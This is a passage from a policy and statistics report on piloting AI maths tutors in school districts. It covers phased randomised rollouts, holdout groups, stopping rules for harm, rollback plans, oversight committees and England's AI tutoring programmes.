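Staff can undermine a lottery between year groups more easily than one between schools. In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low had to drop one school because staff moved pupils between grades contrary to the lottery. Their lottery also happened to give Khanmigo mostly to older grades, which had more pupils in remedial sessions, so the Khanmigo grades began with 25% to 30% more pupils. The fixed pairs in the Maths-Whizz trial prevented that sort of accident. Neither trial could measure effects on a whole school, such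 as staff who look after the tutor having less time for the year groups without it.

### A phased launch

A district that has decided to go ahead usually can't train every school at once. It can draw lots for the order in which schools start, and compare those that have started with those still waiting. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge design, because a chart of which schools have the tutor each term looks like a staircase. *The stepped wedge trial design* (Brown and Lilford, 2006) defines it as a design in which the order is random and everyone has the treatment by the end.

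Suppose the 40 remaining schools spend one term without the tutor, then start using it in four groups of ten, one group each term. The district tests pupils every term, so it can compare schools with and without the tutor in the same term, and compare each school with its own earlier results. In *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial*, Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues (2015) call these vertical and horizontal comparisons, and recommend reporting the vertical comparison separately. The horizontal comparison is weaker because a new textbook or a flu outbreak could change scores in the term when a school starts using the tutor.

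The usual analysis combines both and assumes that the tutor has its full effect in the first term and keeps it. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021) show in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* that the answer can be badly wrong if the effect grows or fades. They worked out how much weight the usual analysis gives to the effect in each term of use. The table applies their formula to the four groups of schools, assuming that 15% of the variance is between schools and that 60 pupils are tested per school each term.

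| | First term of use | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the usual analysis | 0.99 | 0.30 | −0.09 | −0.19 |
| Effect of a tutor that improves with use | 0 | 0.05 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.15 SD |
| Effect of a tutor whose benefit fades | 0.15 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.05 SD | 0 |

Both tutors have a true average effect of 0.075 SD. The usual analysis would give an estimate of about −0.02 SD for the one that improves, although it never harms anyone, and about 0.17 SD for the one that fades, which is more than it achieves in any term. The negative weights arise because the analysis compares schools that start later with schools that started early. If the early schools are still improving, the new ones appear to be getting worse.

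The remedy is to estimate a separate effect for each term of use and average them, but the result is less precise. According to Halkiewicz and Alexeev, earlier research found that it commonly takes 1.5 to 3 times as many participants to keep the same chance of finding an effect. A district can't rely on its own data to confirm that the simpler analysis is safe. In a tuberculosis trial that they re-examined, the standard check would have caught a seriously misleading change over time only 37% of the time.

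Another weakness is that every school has the tutor in the last term, which leaves no comparison group to separate the tutor's effect from whatever else happened that term. Keeping some schools waiting until after the final test solves this. In a calculation with 24 groups and five periods, Halkiewicz and Alexeev found that holding back four of the groups cut the variance of the careful analysis by about a third. The district could therefore launch in four groups of eight schools and keep the last eight as a holdout group.

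The district can pause a phased launch after bad results without compromising the randomisation, because a pause delays all the schools still waiting and leaves their order unchanged. Computer-adaptive tests such as STAR Maths produce scores immediately, so the district can look at one group's results before the next group starts.

### Wide use with a holdout group

Once most pupils have the tutor, a holdout group is the only randomised way to find out whether it still works. A few schools make a poor holdout. Comparing eight schools with 32, for example, could at best detect effects of about 0.21 SD or larger, even with good data on earlier scores.

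Leaving out one year group in every school works much better than a lottery between schools. If each of the district's 60 schools has three year groups, draws one at random to go without the tutor for a year and tests 60 pupils in each year group, the minimum detectable effect is about 0.07 SD, assuming the tutor has a similar effect in every school. A lottery between schools would need 228 schools to detect the same effect. The district can also repeat the measurement every year.

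If the district changes the draw each year, no pupil waits long, but the district measures only the effect of one more year with the tutor, because pupils in the comparison group may have had it the year before. About a quarter of the second-year comparison pupils in Tennessee had. Measuring the effect of several years' use would mean keeping the tutor from the same pupils as they move up the school, which their parents may not accept.

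Leaton Gray (2026), in *AI is exposing the limits of education's 'what works' obsession*, argues that trials of this kind may miss the most important question, which is what happens to children's development when they no longer need to do a task themselves. A long-running holdout could answer part of it, because unaided tests would show whether pupils with the tutor gradually fall behind those without it. It couldn't measure the effects of AI outside school, which reach pupils in both groups, or anything the district had not thought to test, such as how well children get on with their teachers.

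### When the tutor changes during the trial

On 29 January 2026, in the second year of the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo so that it opened by default soon after a page loaded, instead of waiting for a click. The researchers found no detectable change in how often pupils sent messages, so the new default probably mattered little to the trial. But every pupil with Khanmigo received it at once, so the researchers could only compare usage before and after.

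A district can ask the supplier not to change the tutor during the trial, but that may mean using an outdated product, and fixes for harmful replies shouldn't wait. For other changes, the supplier could update a randomly chosen half of the tutor classes first and the rest a few weeks later. The main comparison would still be a valid test of the tutor as the supplier ran it that year, and comparing the two halves during the delay would show what the update did.

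Harrison and colleagues distinguish software, which changes quickly, from its functions, such as feedback and adaptive practice, which change more slowly, and from the teaching aim behind them, which changes slowest. Evidence about hints should therefore stay relevant for longer than a count of the software's errors.

### Chatbots at home and the novelty effect

A trial rarely compares AI with no AI, because some pupils in the comparison group will use a chatbot at home. If the chatbot gives similar help, the trial will find a smaller difference. Suppose the tutor adds 0.15 SD for pupils who use it. If 60% of the tutor group use it and nobody in the comparison group uses anything similar, the difference is 0.09 SD. If 20% of the comparison group get the same benefit from a chatbot, the difference drops to 0.06 SD, and detecting it takes 2.25 times as many schools. If chatbots at home harm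 learning, as GPT Base did in Turkey, the school's tutor will look better than it would against pupils with no AI.

Neither result is a mistake, because the district wants to know what the tutor adds to what pupils already do. But it needs to know which tools they already use. Comparison pupils in the Medly trial, for example, were already revising with other websites and apps. The district should keep asking both groups about their AI use during the trial. It shouldn't remove comparison pupils who turn out to use chatbots, since they probably differ from the other comparison pupils.

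Pupils may also try harder with a new tool for a few weeks and then lose interest. Results from Tennessee hint at this. Pupils who got Khanmigo for the first time in the second year improved by 0.219 SD, compared with 0.093 SD among those in their second year with it. Oreopoulos and Low treat the comparison as exploratory because it rests on a small and selected group of pupils. During that year, however, weekly practice rose from 42 to 48 minutes among pupils in the remedial sessions, while the number of chats stayed flat.

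A four-week trial can't detect a novelty effect, so a district should be wary of basing a year's budget on its results. A year-long trial with a test each term can show whether the gain grows or shrinks.

### Are trials too slow for the technology?

Pupils in the Maths-Whizz trial took their first test in summer 2024, and the results came out in June 2026. A supplier could replace an AI tutor's underlying model several times in two years. Schools have to decide in the meantime, and Harrison and colleagues warn that without timely trials, schools may rely on usage figures, satisfaction surveys and suppliers' claims.

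A "micro-RCT" is a small randomised trial that teachers run themselves and can repeat with new classes and new versions. The Medly evaluation combined 39 of them in biology, chemistry and physics. Pupils in both groups revised for about 30 minutes a week, and after four weeks those offered Medly did 0.33 SD better (plausible range 0.18 to 0.48). The estimates were positive in all three subjects.

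That is good evidence that this version of Medly beat ordinary revision on a topic pupils had just practised. It doesn't show whether pupils would do better in their GCSEs. The test had only five questions, and an AI marked it before teachers checked the marks. The effect on a broad test would often be only a quarter to half as large, about 0.08 to 0.17 SD, which a trial in 40 schools might easily miss. More of the comparison pupils skipped the final test (33%, against 28% of those with Medly), and Medly paid for the evaluation.

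Running the trial four times at the same size would halve the range of uncertainty if the tutor's effect stayed the same, but it would not correct a bias that all four trials shared, such as a narrow test. Rapid trials are most useful for choosing between versions and catching harm early, and a district can run them within a term. The district still needs the slower trial before committing to years of licences and reorganised lessons.

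### Is it fair to make some pupils wait?

It would be wrong for a district to draw lots for who goes without an AI tutor if it already knew the tutor helped. Hargreaves and colleagues argue that, in trials generally, delaying a treatment to measure its effect is justified only if there is real uncertainty about whether it works. The exception is a launch that has to happen in phases anyway, where somebody must go last. There is real uncertainty about AI tutors, since pupils have gained, lost or seen no difference depending on the tool, so those who wait may be avoiding a harm.

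When there aren't enough licences, devices or trainers for everyone, districts that don't hold a lottery usually serve the schools that ask first, which tend to be the best organised. A lottery can favour the schools with the greatest need. For example, the district could randomly choose two in three high-poverty schools and one in three others to get the tutor, provided that it compares schools with and without the tutor separately within each group.

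Researchers ran randomised trials even when schools were shut. In Botswana, the local charity Young 1ove collected 7,550 phone numbers a few days before schools closed in March 2020. *School's Out* (Angrist, Bergman and Matsheng, 2020) describes how the team piloted its lessons for two weeks and then randomly assigned about 4,500 families to three groups. One received weekly maths problems by text message, another received the texts and a weekly phone call from an instructor, and the third received neither. The calls and texts together raised scores by 0.12 SD, while texts alone had no effect on average. The results were available by November, so the trial took less time than American states needed to resume their tests.

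The calls in Botswana reduced the share of children who could do no arithmetic by 52% in the first round of tests but by only 31% in the second. The researchers couldn't tell whether families had tired of the calls or whether the calls mattered less once schools had partly reopened. An AI tutor's effect may fade for either reason, and a district would need a comparison group in each period to notice.

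Angrist, Ainomugisha and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile education builds resilience during shocks in five countries*, repeated the experiment with about 17,000 children in India, Kenya, Nepal, the Philippines and Uganda between late 2020 and mid-2022. They randomised some children by household and others by school year group. Phone calls combined with text messages raised scores by 0.32 SD on average, and government teachers did at least as well as charity staff in the two countries where the two were compared. Results improved from one trial to the next as instructors got better at matching lessons to each child's level.

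*Live tutoring calls did not improve learning during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a similar programme that failed in Sierra Leone. Angrist and colleagues suggest that it failed because its calls followed a national radio course and did not adjust to what each child knew. Both programmes offered children a weekly conversation with a teacher when they had little else, and few people would have guessed that only one would work. On average, children in Sierra Leone's comparison group lost no learning by missing the calls.

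## When should a rollout be paused or stopped?

If the district in the 40-school trial tests pupils every term, it can stop a harmful tutor before the end of the year. But it can't simply stop whenever a result is statistically significant (at least 1.96 standard errors from zero). Even if the tutor makes no difference, luck produces such a result 5% of the time, so each additional test gives the tutor another chance of looking harmful.

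### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how much repeated testing raises the chance of a false positive. If a treatment has no effect and researchers test the growing data at the 5% level each time, they will find a significant difference at some point in 11% of trials with three checks, 19% with ten and 32% with fifty. A dashboard that recalculates the tutor's effect every week of the school year comes close to fifty checks.

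Three unrelated tests would give a false alarm in 14% of trials (1 − 0.95³). The real figure for three checks is lower because each check includes the data from earlier ones, so the results tend to be similar. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guideline for reporting randomised trials, gives 19% for five checks, but Pocock's figure for five is 14%. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* gives nearly 20% for ten checks.

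Many researchers used to check a trial's results partway through without a rule for when to stop. Pocock surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had interim analyses. Of the 38 whose researchers answered his question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

### Limits that allow for several checks

The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence at each check, measured by z, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. Pocock's method sets the same limit for z at every check. With three checks, the limit is 2.29. By chance alone, z would pass that limit in either direction 2.2% of the time at any one check, and 5% of the time at least once in the three checks.

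O'Brien and Fleming proposed stopping limits that start strict and loosen with each check. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) gives the limit at check j of K as the final limit multiplied by √(K/j). According to the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*, the final limit for three checks is 2.00, so the first is about 3.47 and the second about 2.45.

Pocock's rule makes it easier to stop a trial early, but a z of 2.1 at the end no longer counts as significant. O'Brien and Fleming's rule leaves the final test almost unchanged. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* shows that, to keep a 90% chance of finding a real effect, a trial with three checks needs 15% more participants under Pocock's rule and less than 2% more under O'Brien and Fleming's.

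Both rules require the district to fix the number and timing of checks beforehand. Lan and DeMets removed this requirement in 1983 with "alpha spending", which sets how much of the 5% false-alarm rate researchers may have used by the time a given share of the data is in. In an example from *Sequential Analysis*, researchers planned the first of three checks at a third of the data but did it at 38%. The level for that check rose from 2.26% to 2.53%, and the level for the next fell from 2.17% to 2.04%. A district could adjust in the same way if snow delayed a test. It could not add a check in response to a bad-looking result, since that would raise the false-alarm rate again.

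Confidence sequences let researchers check results without a set schedule. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is reliable for one look at the data. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) describes how to build a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true effect, however often researchers look and whenever they stop. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones, but typically less than twice as wide.

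The extra width makes real effects harder to find. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated medical trials with 20 evenly spaced checks. Limits designed for those checks found a real effect 86% of the time, compared with 72% for a related method that is valid at any moment, but the second method did better under continuous monitoring. Fixed limits therefore suit termly tests, while confidence sequences suit attendance and other records that arrive daily. In a simulated trial of message alerts in *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022), the analyst would probably have stopped a harmful alert at time point 210 of 500.

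### The rules in the 40-school trial

With good data on earlier scores, the standard error in the 40-school trial is about 0.06 SD. Suppose the tutor causes a loss of 0.46 SD, as a mostly remote year did at high-poverty American schools, and the loss builds up evenly over three terms. The table compares the average z this would give with the two sets of limits. It also includes a loss of 0.07 SD, the earlier estimate for a bad tutor that takes over one maths lesson in five.

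| | After term 1 | After term 2 | After term 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock's limit | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| O'Brien and Fleming's limit | 3.47 | 2.45 | 2.00 |
| z for a loss of 0.46 SD | 2.6 | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| z for a loss of 0.07 SD | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

With the larger loss, Pocock's rule has about a 60% chance of stopping the rollout after the first term, and O'Brien and Fleming's has about an 18% chance. Both would almost certainly stop it by the end of the second.

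By then the pupils have lost another 0.15 SD. The cheaper tutoring in the Chicago trials cost about $1,200 per pupil for a gain of 0.085 SD. At that price, making up one term's loss would cost roughly $2,200 per pupil, or $2.6 million for the 1,200 pupils tested in the 20 tutor schools. The cost would be higher if the gains from repeated tutoring did not fully add up.

Neither rule would normally catch the smaller loss at all, so a district could go on causing it for years.

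### When the same pupils take every test

Standard stopping limits assume that each check adds an equal batch of new, independent data, as when a cancer trial recruits another 25 patients. Testing the same pupils again adds no new schools, so the standard error stays near 0.06 SD each term. The effect also changes as pupils spend longer with the tutor.

*Independent Increments and Group Sequential Tests* (Tsiatis and Davidian, 2025) shows how to combine the results from successive checks so that the standard limits are valid again. A simpler method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% equally between the three tests. Each test needs a z of 2.39, or about 2.5 with only 40 schools, and the overall false-alarm rate can't exceed 5%, however closely the three results are related. On average, a loss on the pandemic scale would just reach the z limit after one term.

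A district that had already written Pocock's or O'Brien and Fleming's limits into its plan would not have made a serious mistake. The chance of a false alarm is at most the sum of the chances at each check, which is 6.6% for Pocock's limits and 6.0% for O'Brien and Fleming's.

A phased launch, in which schools start in groups, needs more care. *Group sequential designs for stepped-wedge cluster randomised trials* (Grayling, Wason and Mander, 2017) shows how to add interim checks to this kind of trial. In its examples, stopping early cut the expected number of participants by up to 31% when the treatment had no effect. But the model assumes that the treatment works equally well in every period, so the district should base decisions about stopping on comparisons between schools in the same term.

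### Separate rules for benefit, futility and harm

*A systematic review of randomised controlled trials* found 43 heart-disease trials that used limits of this kind, and 29 of them stopped early. Researchers ended 14 because the treatment worked, nine because of safety concerns and five because the trial had little chance of success (futility). A school trial needs a different rule for each of these reasons, because the consequences of a mistake differ.

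The rule for stopping a trial early because the tutor appears to work should be strict. Pupils who wait another term for a good tutor lose only a little learning, whereas patients may die while a trial of a good drug continues. An early gain may also fade as the novelty wears off. O'Brien and Fleming's limits are suitable because they allow an early stop only for a very large effect.

Test scores are of little use for detecting futility in a trial of this size. The trial can rule out a gain of 0.05 SD only if the whole confidence interval lies below that value. The interval extends 0.12 SD either side of the estimate, so the estimated effect would have to be a loss of about 0.07 SD.

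A district can judge sooner from usage data. If 10% of pupils use the tutor, they must gain an average of 0.5 SD to raise the mean for all pupils by 0.05 SD. If 20% use it, they must gain 0.25 SD, which is more than most large school programmes achieve. A district could reasonably end a trial after half a term if fewer than 20% of pupils were using the tutor each week and efforts to raise that share had failed. *Sequential Analysis* recommends letting researchers override a futility rule, which makes sense here because low usage can result from a faulty login system rather than a lack of interest.

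Some districts may want a tutor that leaves scores unchanged, for example because it saves teachers time. They need to know that it doesn't lower scores by more than the largest loss they would accept, which statisticians call the non-inferiority margin. Finding no significant loss isn't enough, because a small trial often misses a real one. The confidence interval has to exclude any loss as large as the margin or larger.

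If the margin is a loss of 0.05 SD, the tutor would pass the 40-school trial only if its estimated effect were a gain of about 0.07 SD. A tutor with no true effect would pass 13% of the time. A lottery between year groups, with a standard error of about 0.036 SD, lowers the required gain to 0.02 SD and raises that tutor's chance of passing to 29%. A wider margin is easier to meet, but a margin of 0.10 SD would allow a loss as big as the median gain from the school programmes in Kraft's data.

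### Waiting for significance is a choice

Suppose the estimate after the spring test is a loss of 0.10 SD (z = 1.67). A tutor with no effect would produce an estimate at least that far from zero about 10% of the time (p = 0.10). The loss isn't significant by the usual standard, so the district might report no evidence of harm and continue the rollout.

But parents of pupils with the tutor would want to know how likely it is to be doing harm. For someone with no prior view of the tutor, there is about a 95% chance that its effect is negative and about an 80% chance that the loss exceeds 0.05 SD. If the district carries on, it accepts these risks on the pupils' behalf.

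The answer depends on what people believed beforehand. Someone who expected a gain of about 0.05 SD, and thought an effect outside −0.05 to 0.15 unlikely, would put the chance of harm at only 62%. A supplier might well hold that view, so the district should agree before the trial whose prior view to use. Starting with no view is a reasonable default for a new product, since AI tutors have produced both gains and losses.

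A rule that pauses the tutor whenever the chance of harm reaches 95% also produces false alarms. Sokolova and Sokolov found that declaring success whenever the probability passed 97.5% gave a false-positive rate of about 13.5% over 20 checks. Cutting that rate to 2.5% required a threshold of about 99.8%. If a tutor makes no difference, the 95% rule with three termly checks would still pause it in 5% to 14% of trials, depending on how closely the three results agree.

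That is too often if the tutor is withdrawn permanently but acceptable if it is paused for a few weeks. Medical researchers are more cautious about stopping, and generally stop for safety when the harms clearly outweigh the potential benefits, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials, an online guide to trials in ordinary health care. Schools can act sooner because pupils who lose the tutor go back to lessons that already worked, whereas some patients have no other treatment.

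### Proposed triggers

The triggers in this table are proposals for the 40-school trial. They are based on what happened to pupils during the pandemic, and no district has tried them.

| Signal | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on a termly test | Estimated loss of 0.10 SD | Pause the tutor in all schools |
| Average score on a termly test | Estimated loss of 0.15 SD (z of 2.5) | Withdraw the tutor |
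| Score at high-poverty schools alone | Estimated loss of 0.11 SD | Pause it in those schools |
| Gap between low and high starters in the same schools | Widens by 0.05 SD | Redesign, and pause for low starters if their own scores fall |
| Chronic absence | Rises by 3 percentage points more than in comparison schools | Investigate within two weeks, and pause if the tutor is a likely cause |
| Pupils missing from a test | 5 percentage points more than in comparison schools | Add no schools until staff have traced the missing pupils |
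| A termly test that doesn't take place | Any | Add no schools until it does |
| Serious harm to a pupil | One credible report | Switch the tutor off the same day |

High-poverty schools need their own trigger because an average across all schools can hide their losses. Suppose half of the 40 schools are high-poverty, and the tutor causes a loss on the pandemic scale in those schools but none elsewhere. After one term, the average loss across all 40 is only 0.08 SD, and the trigger for all schools has about a 35% chance of going off. The separate trigger has about a 70% chance, even though it uses data from half as many schools. It is set to go off at only about a 90% probability of harm, because pupils in high-poverty schools lost the most from remote teaching.

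The trigger for a widening gap is 0.05 SD, the figure from the earlier example with two groups of pupils. On the assumptions of the 40-school trial, the measured gap would widen by that much by chance about one time in seven, so this trigger alone shouldn't pause the tutor for everyone. It also misses any loss that classmates share, so it can't replace the trigger for high-poverty schools.

The trigger for chronic absence would be reached well before a rise as large as the eight points that American schools saw after the pandemic. If changes in chronic absence typically vary by about four points between schools, chance will typically shift the difference between two groups of 20 schools by about 1.3 points, and will rarely produce a difference of three. The district should check the four-point assumption against its own records.

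A harmful tutor can appear to help if weaker pupils miss the test. Suppose 5% of pupils in the tutor schools are absent, and they would have scored 0.8 SD below the rest of the year group. The measured average is then about 0.04 SD too high, which is most of the 0.05 SD gain that the stage gate requires. Adjusting for earlier scores removes much of this error, but not any part that arises because the absent pupils have learned less since those earlier tests.

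The rule on cancelled tests also comes from the pandemic, when Congress had to divide the relief money without test results. Without this rule, a district that cancelled a test in a difficult term could keep adding schools despite having no results.

Serious harm to one pupil can justify a pause without a statistical test. *INcreasing Adolescent social and Community supporT (INACT)*, the plan for a school pilot, is a useful model because it defines serious events beforehand as threats to life, such as suicidal intent. School safeguarding leads and the staff who deliver the programme judge whether an event is related to it, and the researchers then report serious or related events to the sponsor and an independent committee. For an AI tutor, the definition should also include replies that encourage self-harm or contain sexual content, even if the pupil seems unaffected, because every other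 pupil is using the same version.

### Pause, narrow, redesign or withdraw

During a pause, pupils stop using the tutor for perhaps four weeks while staff look for the cause of the problem. The pause should end on a set date with a written decision, or it may become a withdrawal that nobody has had to justify.

Narrowing a rollout keeps the tutor only where it seems safe. If a tutor had the results that Gemini had in Sierra Leone, the district might keep it in grade 8 and stop using it in grade 7. The district should narrow only by categories it named before the trial, such as year group or school poverty, because if it divided pupils in enough ways, it could always find some group that seemed to gain.

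Redesign makes sense when the cause of a fault is known. If the chats show that pupils mostly ask for answers, the supplier can add hidden instructions that limit the tutor to giving hints, as Bastani and colleagues did with GPT Tutor. The new version then has to pass the early stages again, including the bench test, because fixing one fault may introduce another.

A district should withdraw the tutor when the learning loss is large, when a redesigned version fails again, or when the supplier can't explain a serious harm. It should keep testing the pupils who used the tutor, preferably for at least a year, to find out whether they catch up. Many pupils who fell behind in the pandemic did not.

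### What a rollback plan contains

A rollback plan says how the school will work without the tutor. The district should write it before the first pupil logs in and rehearse it in one school, since a plan that depends on a supplier's help desk may not work on a Friday afternoon. The plan needs to contain:

- the names of two people who can each switch off every account the same day without asking the supplier
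- lessons and practice materials for the time the tutor used to fill, ready for teachers to use the next morning
- a contract that lets the district leave without a penalty, return to an earlier version and keep the chat records it needs for an investigation
- a letter to parents that explains what happened and whom to contact
- money for pupils who have fallen behind, with the rule for who receives it

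The last item is the most expensive and the easiest to leave out. A licence may cost $15 per pupil, as Khanmigo's did in Tennessee, while the repair could cost thousands. A district that can't set aside the full amount can limit its risk by starting with fewer schools.

Stopping can also upset pupils. In *A cluster randomised, 16-week, parallel-group multicentre trial* of a digital wellbeing programme, schools can withdraw freely until lessons begin, but after that they have to consider the wellbeing and expectations of children and parents. Teachers should tell pupils beforehand that the AI tutor is being tested and may be withdrawn.

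### Who decides?

The people who chose the tutor are poorly placed to judge whether to stop using it, because stopping means admitting that they chose badly. Medical trials often have an independent data monitoring committee, made up of a few doctors and statisticians who see the results for each group during the trial and advise on whether to continue.

Trials of teaching methods seem to do this much less often. *Whole School SEND (WSS) Review* is the plan for a trial in 160 English secondary schools of a programme for pupils with special educational needs. It says a formal committee "is not required" because the risk to pupils is minimal, although the researchers would review the data as they arrived. They planned to collect the first exam results two years after schools were due to start acting on the programme in September 2021. *Pragmatic clustered randomised control trial to evaluate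 a self-regulated learning intervention*, the plan for a trial in at least 56 South Australian primary schools, includes no interim analyses and leaves it to teachers to stop the programme if they think it is ineffectual or harmful.

School trials about mental health more often have a committee. The one for *Examining the impact of a universal social and emotional learning intervention (Passport)* includes two statisticians, a safeguarding expert and an expert on social and emotional learning. It meets three times a year. But the trial in *Protocol for a cluster randomized control trial* has no formal committee, even though its workshops encourage boys to seek help and its facilitators are trained in suicide prevention.

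"Minimal risk" was a fair judgement for a staff training programme, but it is harder to defend for a chatbot that talks alone with thousands of children and whose effects on learning have ranged from clear gains to clear losses. A committee also costs little. Five people could do the work in three or four meetings a year, for example a statistician, a testing expert, a safeguarding lead, a parent and a maths teacher from another district. None should have a link with the supplier or have helped choose the tutor.

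The committee should meet within two weeks of each termly test and advise the head of the district, who must answer in writing if they reject its advice. Pocock thought the final decision in a trial would always involve judgement, but wanted the statistics to be a primary factor. Written triggers help keep them one, because anyone who overrides a trigger has to give a reason.

Pocock also advised some secrecy about results during a trial, because interesting but uncertain differences can change how participants behave. If teachers in the comparison schools heard that the tutor was working, they might encourage pupils to use a similar chatbot. But parents have a good claim to know what their children's schools have found. The district could publish the triggers before the trial and each decision as the committee makes it, then release the full figures after the last test.

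### The case against stopping early

Trials that stop early tend to overestimate effects. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* reports a simulation with ten checks in which the true effect was 0.35 SD. The trials that reached significance showed an average effect of 0.53 SD, because trials with high results by chance were the most likely to stop. Estimates of harm are also inflated in this way. Under the proposed rules, the district withdraws a tutor only after an estimated loss of at least 0.15 SD, so the loss it reports on withdrawal will be at least that large, even if the true loss is 0.05 SD. It should present the estimate as the reason for withdrawal and warn other districts that the true loss is probably smaller.

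The more serious objection is that triggers can end useful programmes. Teachers need time to learn a new tool, and Khanmigo's estimated gain was much larger in its second year than in its first. A tutor that truly adds 0.05 SD over the year has less than a 5% chance of setting off the trigger for the average effect, but up to a 14% chance of setting off the one for high-poverty schools. If a tutor has no effect, the chance that at least one of the two triggers goes off is between one in eight and one in three.

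The triggers also often miss real harm. If a tutor causes a loss of 0.07 SD by the end of the year, the final test has only about a 30% chance of showing a loss of 0.10 SD or more. Raising the limits to avoid pausing good tutors would miss more harmful ones, and lowering them would pause more good ones. Only a more precise trial, with more schools or a lottery between year groups, would reduce both errors.

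An unnecessary four-week pause would lose pupils at most about a tenth of the tutor's yearly benefit, or 0.005 SD for a tutor that adds 0.05 SD a year. If a harm on the scale of the pandemic's goes undetected, they lose 0.15 SD for every term it continues. The triggers can therefore be set to give many false alarms, provided that pauses are short and the tutor comes back when the committee finds nothing wrong.

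## How do current rollouts compare with such a design?

England's plan comes closest to a staged rollout, but ministers set the launch date before they had any results, and results from the largest trials will almost certainly come after it. Several American districts have given pupils AI or banned it without keeping a comparison group.

In January 2026 ministers said AI tutors would be available to schools by the end of 2027 and could support up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year, according to the UK government's *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*. To that end, the Pioneer Programme pays companies to develop AI tutors with schools, and the EdTech Testbed evaluates educational technology, including AI.

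Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026) reports that six British companies were chosen as Pioneers. The official programme page, *AI Classroom Tutors*, lists eight companies, perhaps because Computer Weekly left out foreign firms. Google was one of the first eight but dropped out within weeks, and PA Consulting took its place. The government wouldn't discuss the negotiations but said it could not offer one supplier better terms than the others, as Kenney reported in *Google no longer helping government develop AI tutoring tools for schools*.

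The January plan covered Years 9 to 11 (ages 13 to 16). The programme now covers only Years 9 and 10, which should have cut the number of pupils by about a third, but the figure is still 450,000. That figure is best read as the most pupils the tools could reach. If only 19% used them, as with the on-demand tutoring that Robinson and colleagues studied, that would be about 85,000 pupils.

| | Pioneer Programme | EdTech Testbed |
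|---|---|---|
| Stage gate | The underlying AI models must pass a benchmark before trials | Only the most promising tools go on to large trials |
| Comparison group | None announced for the first pilots | Yes, in the large trials |
| Unaided test | None named | None named so far |
| Measure of the gap | Officials promise to measure the effect on disadvantaged pupils | The same promise, with no target |
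| Stopping rule | A general promise to drop tools that don't work | None announced |

### The benchmark

Teachers are helping to write England's benchmark, a fixed set of test conversations with agreed rules for marking the AI's replies. It will cover teaching quality and safety. It resembles the bench test proposed earlier, except that it checks the AI model that a product is built on instead of the finished tutor.

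In the Turkish experiment, GPT Base and GPT Tutor both ran on GPT-4, but only GPT Base lowered exam scores. A benchmark of the model alone would have scored them the same. The finished products must also meet the Department for Education's safety standards, but those don't measure whether pupils learn. Officials say the benchmark isn't yet intended to help schools judge which tools are suitable.

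The benchmark may also have come too late for the first pilots. According to the UK government's *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, companies were due to start testing in schools in summer 2026, under teacher supervision. The programme page still listed the benchmark as in "discovery" after the government had chosen the eight companies.

### Rapid evaluations and large trials

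The Testbed has £23 million over four years and will involve more than 1,000 schools and colleges. The Education Endowment Foundation's *New partnership with the Department for Education to build the evidence base* describes two stages, starting with up to 100 rapid evaluations. In the second stage, the foundation will spend £7 million on up to 15 randomised trials or other robust evaluations of the most promising tools, or roughly £470,000 each if all 15 go ahead.

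If the schools were divided evenly, each rapid evaluation would have about ten. With 640 pupils chosen at random, as in the third stage proposed earlier, the standard error would be about 0.05 SD. Even if none of the 100 tools had any effect, the 15 with the best results would by chance show an average gain of about 0.08 SD, the same as Maths-Whizz achieved in its large trial. So a good result in the first stage is a reason to run a larger trial, but a poor basis for buying the tool.

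Some gains also shrank in later trials on the Education Endowment Foundation's list of completed technology trials. Accelerated Reader, a reading program, produced three months of extra progress in its first trial and none in a larger one. The gain from ABRA, another reading program, fell from three months to two. Stop and Think, a program about counterintuitive ideas in maths and science, kept its gain of two months.

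The Testbed also covers tools that save teachers time or help pupils with special needs, so its 15 large trials may not include any of the eight AI tutors.

### Can results arrive before the launch?

The foundation will pick tools for the large trials from the rapid evaluations, so a year-long trial of an AI tutor could hardly start before September 2027. Its trial of another reading program, Reading Plus, ran in the 2024–25 school year, and the report was due in September 2026. On the same timetable, the report on a 2027–28 trial would be due in autumn 2029, nearly two years after the launch deadline. The Department for Education (2026) has scheduled the Testbed to run until the 2029–30 financial year, so officials presumably know that results could arrive after the launch.

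Smaller trials could produce results in time. The tutor from Eedi, one of the Pioneers, is already part of the 2026–27 trial that Goel registered. That trial measures the effect on the income gap, and its results could arrive before the end of 2027 if the analysis takes only a few months. They would cover one maths tutor, while the programme also includes English, science and modern languages.

The government could still run a trial in 2027 by phasing the launch and drawing lots to decide the order in which schools start. According to the contract notice for the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, the eight contracts pay only for research and development, and the government would have to buy the tutors themselves through a separate process. That purchase could serve as a stage gate, with the government buying the tutors only if pupils do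 well on an independent test taken without them.

It is less clear who would make the decision. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in July 2026. Kenney wrote that week that nobody knew whether the Department for Education would take over the whole programme.

Schools can also buy an AI tutor without waiting for the government. Schools Week's *The companies launching AI tutors to ‘transform the attainment gap’* reports that Third Space Learning planned to replace its human maths tutors with an AI called Skye in 200 schools.

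### Objections in England

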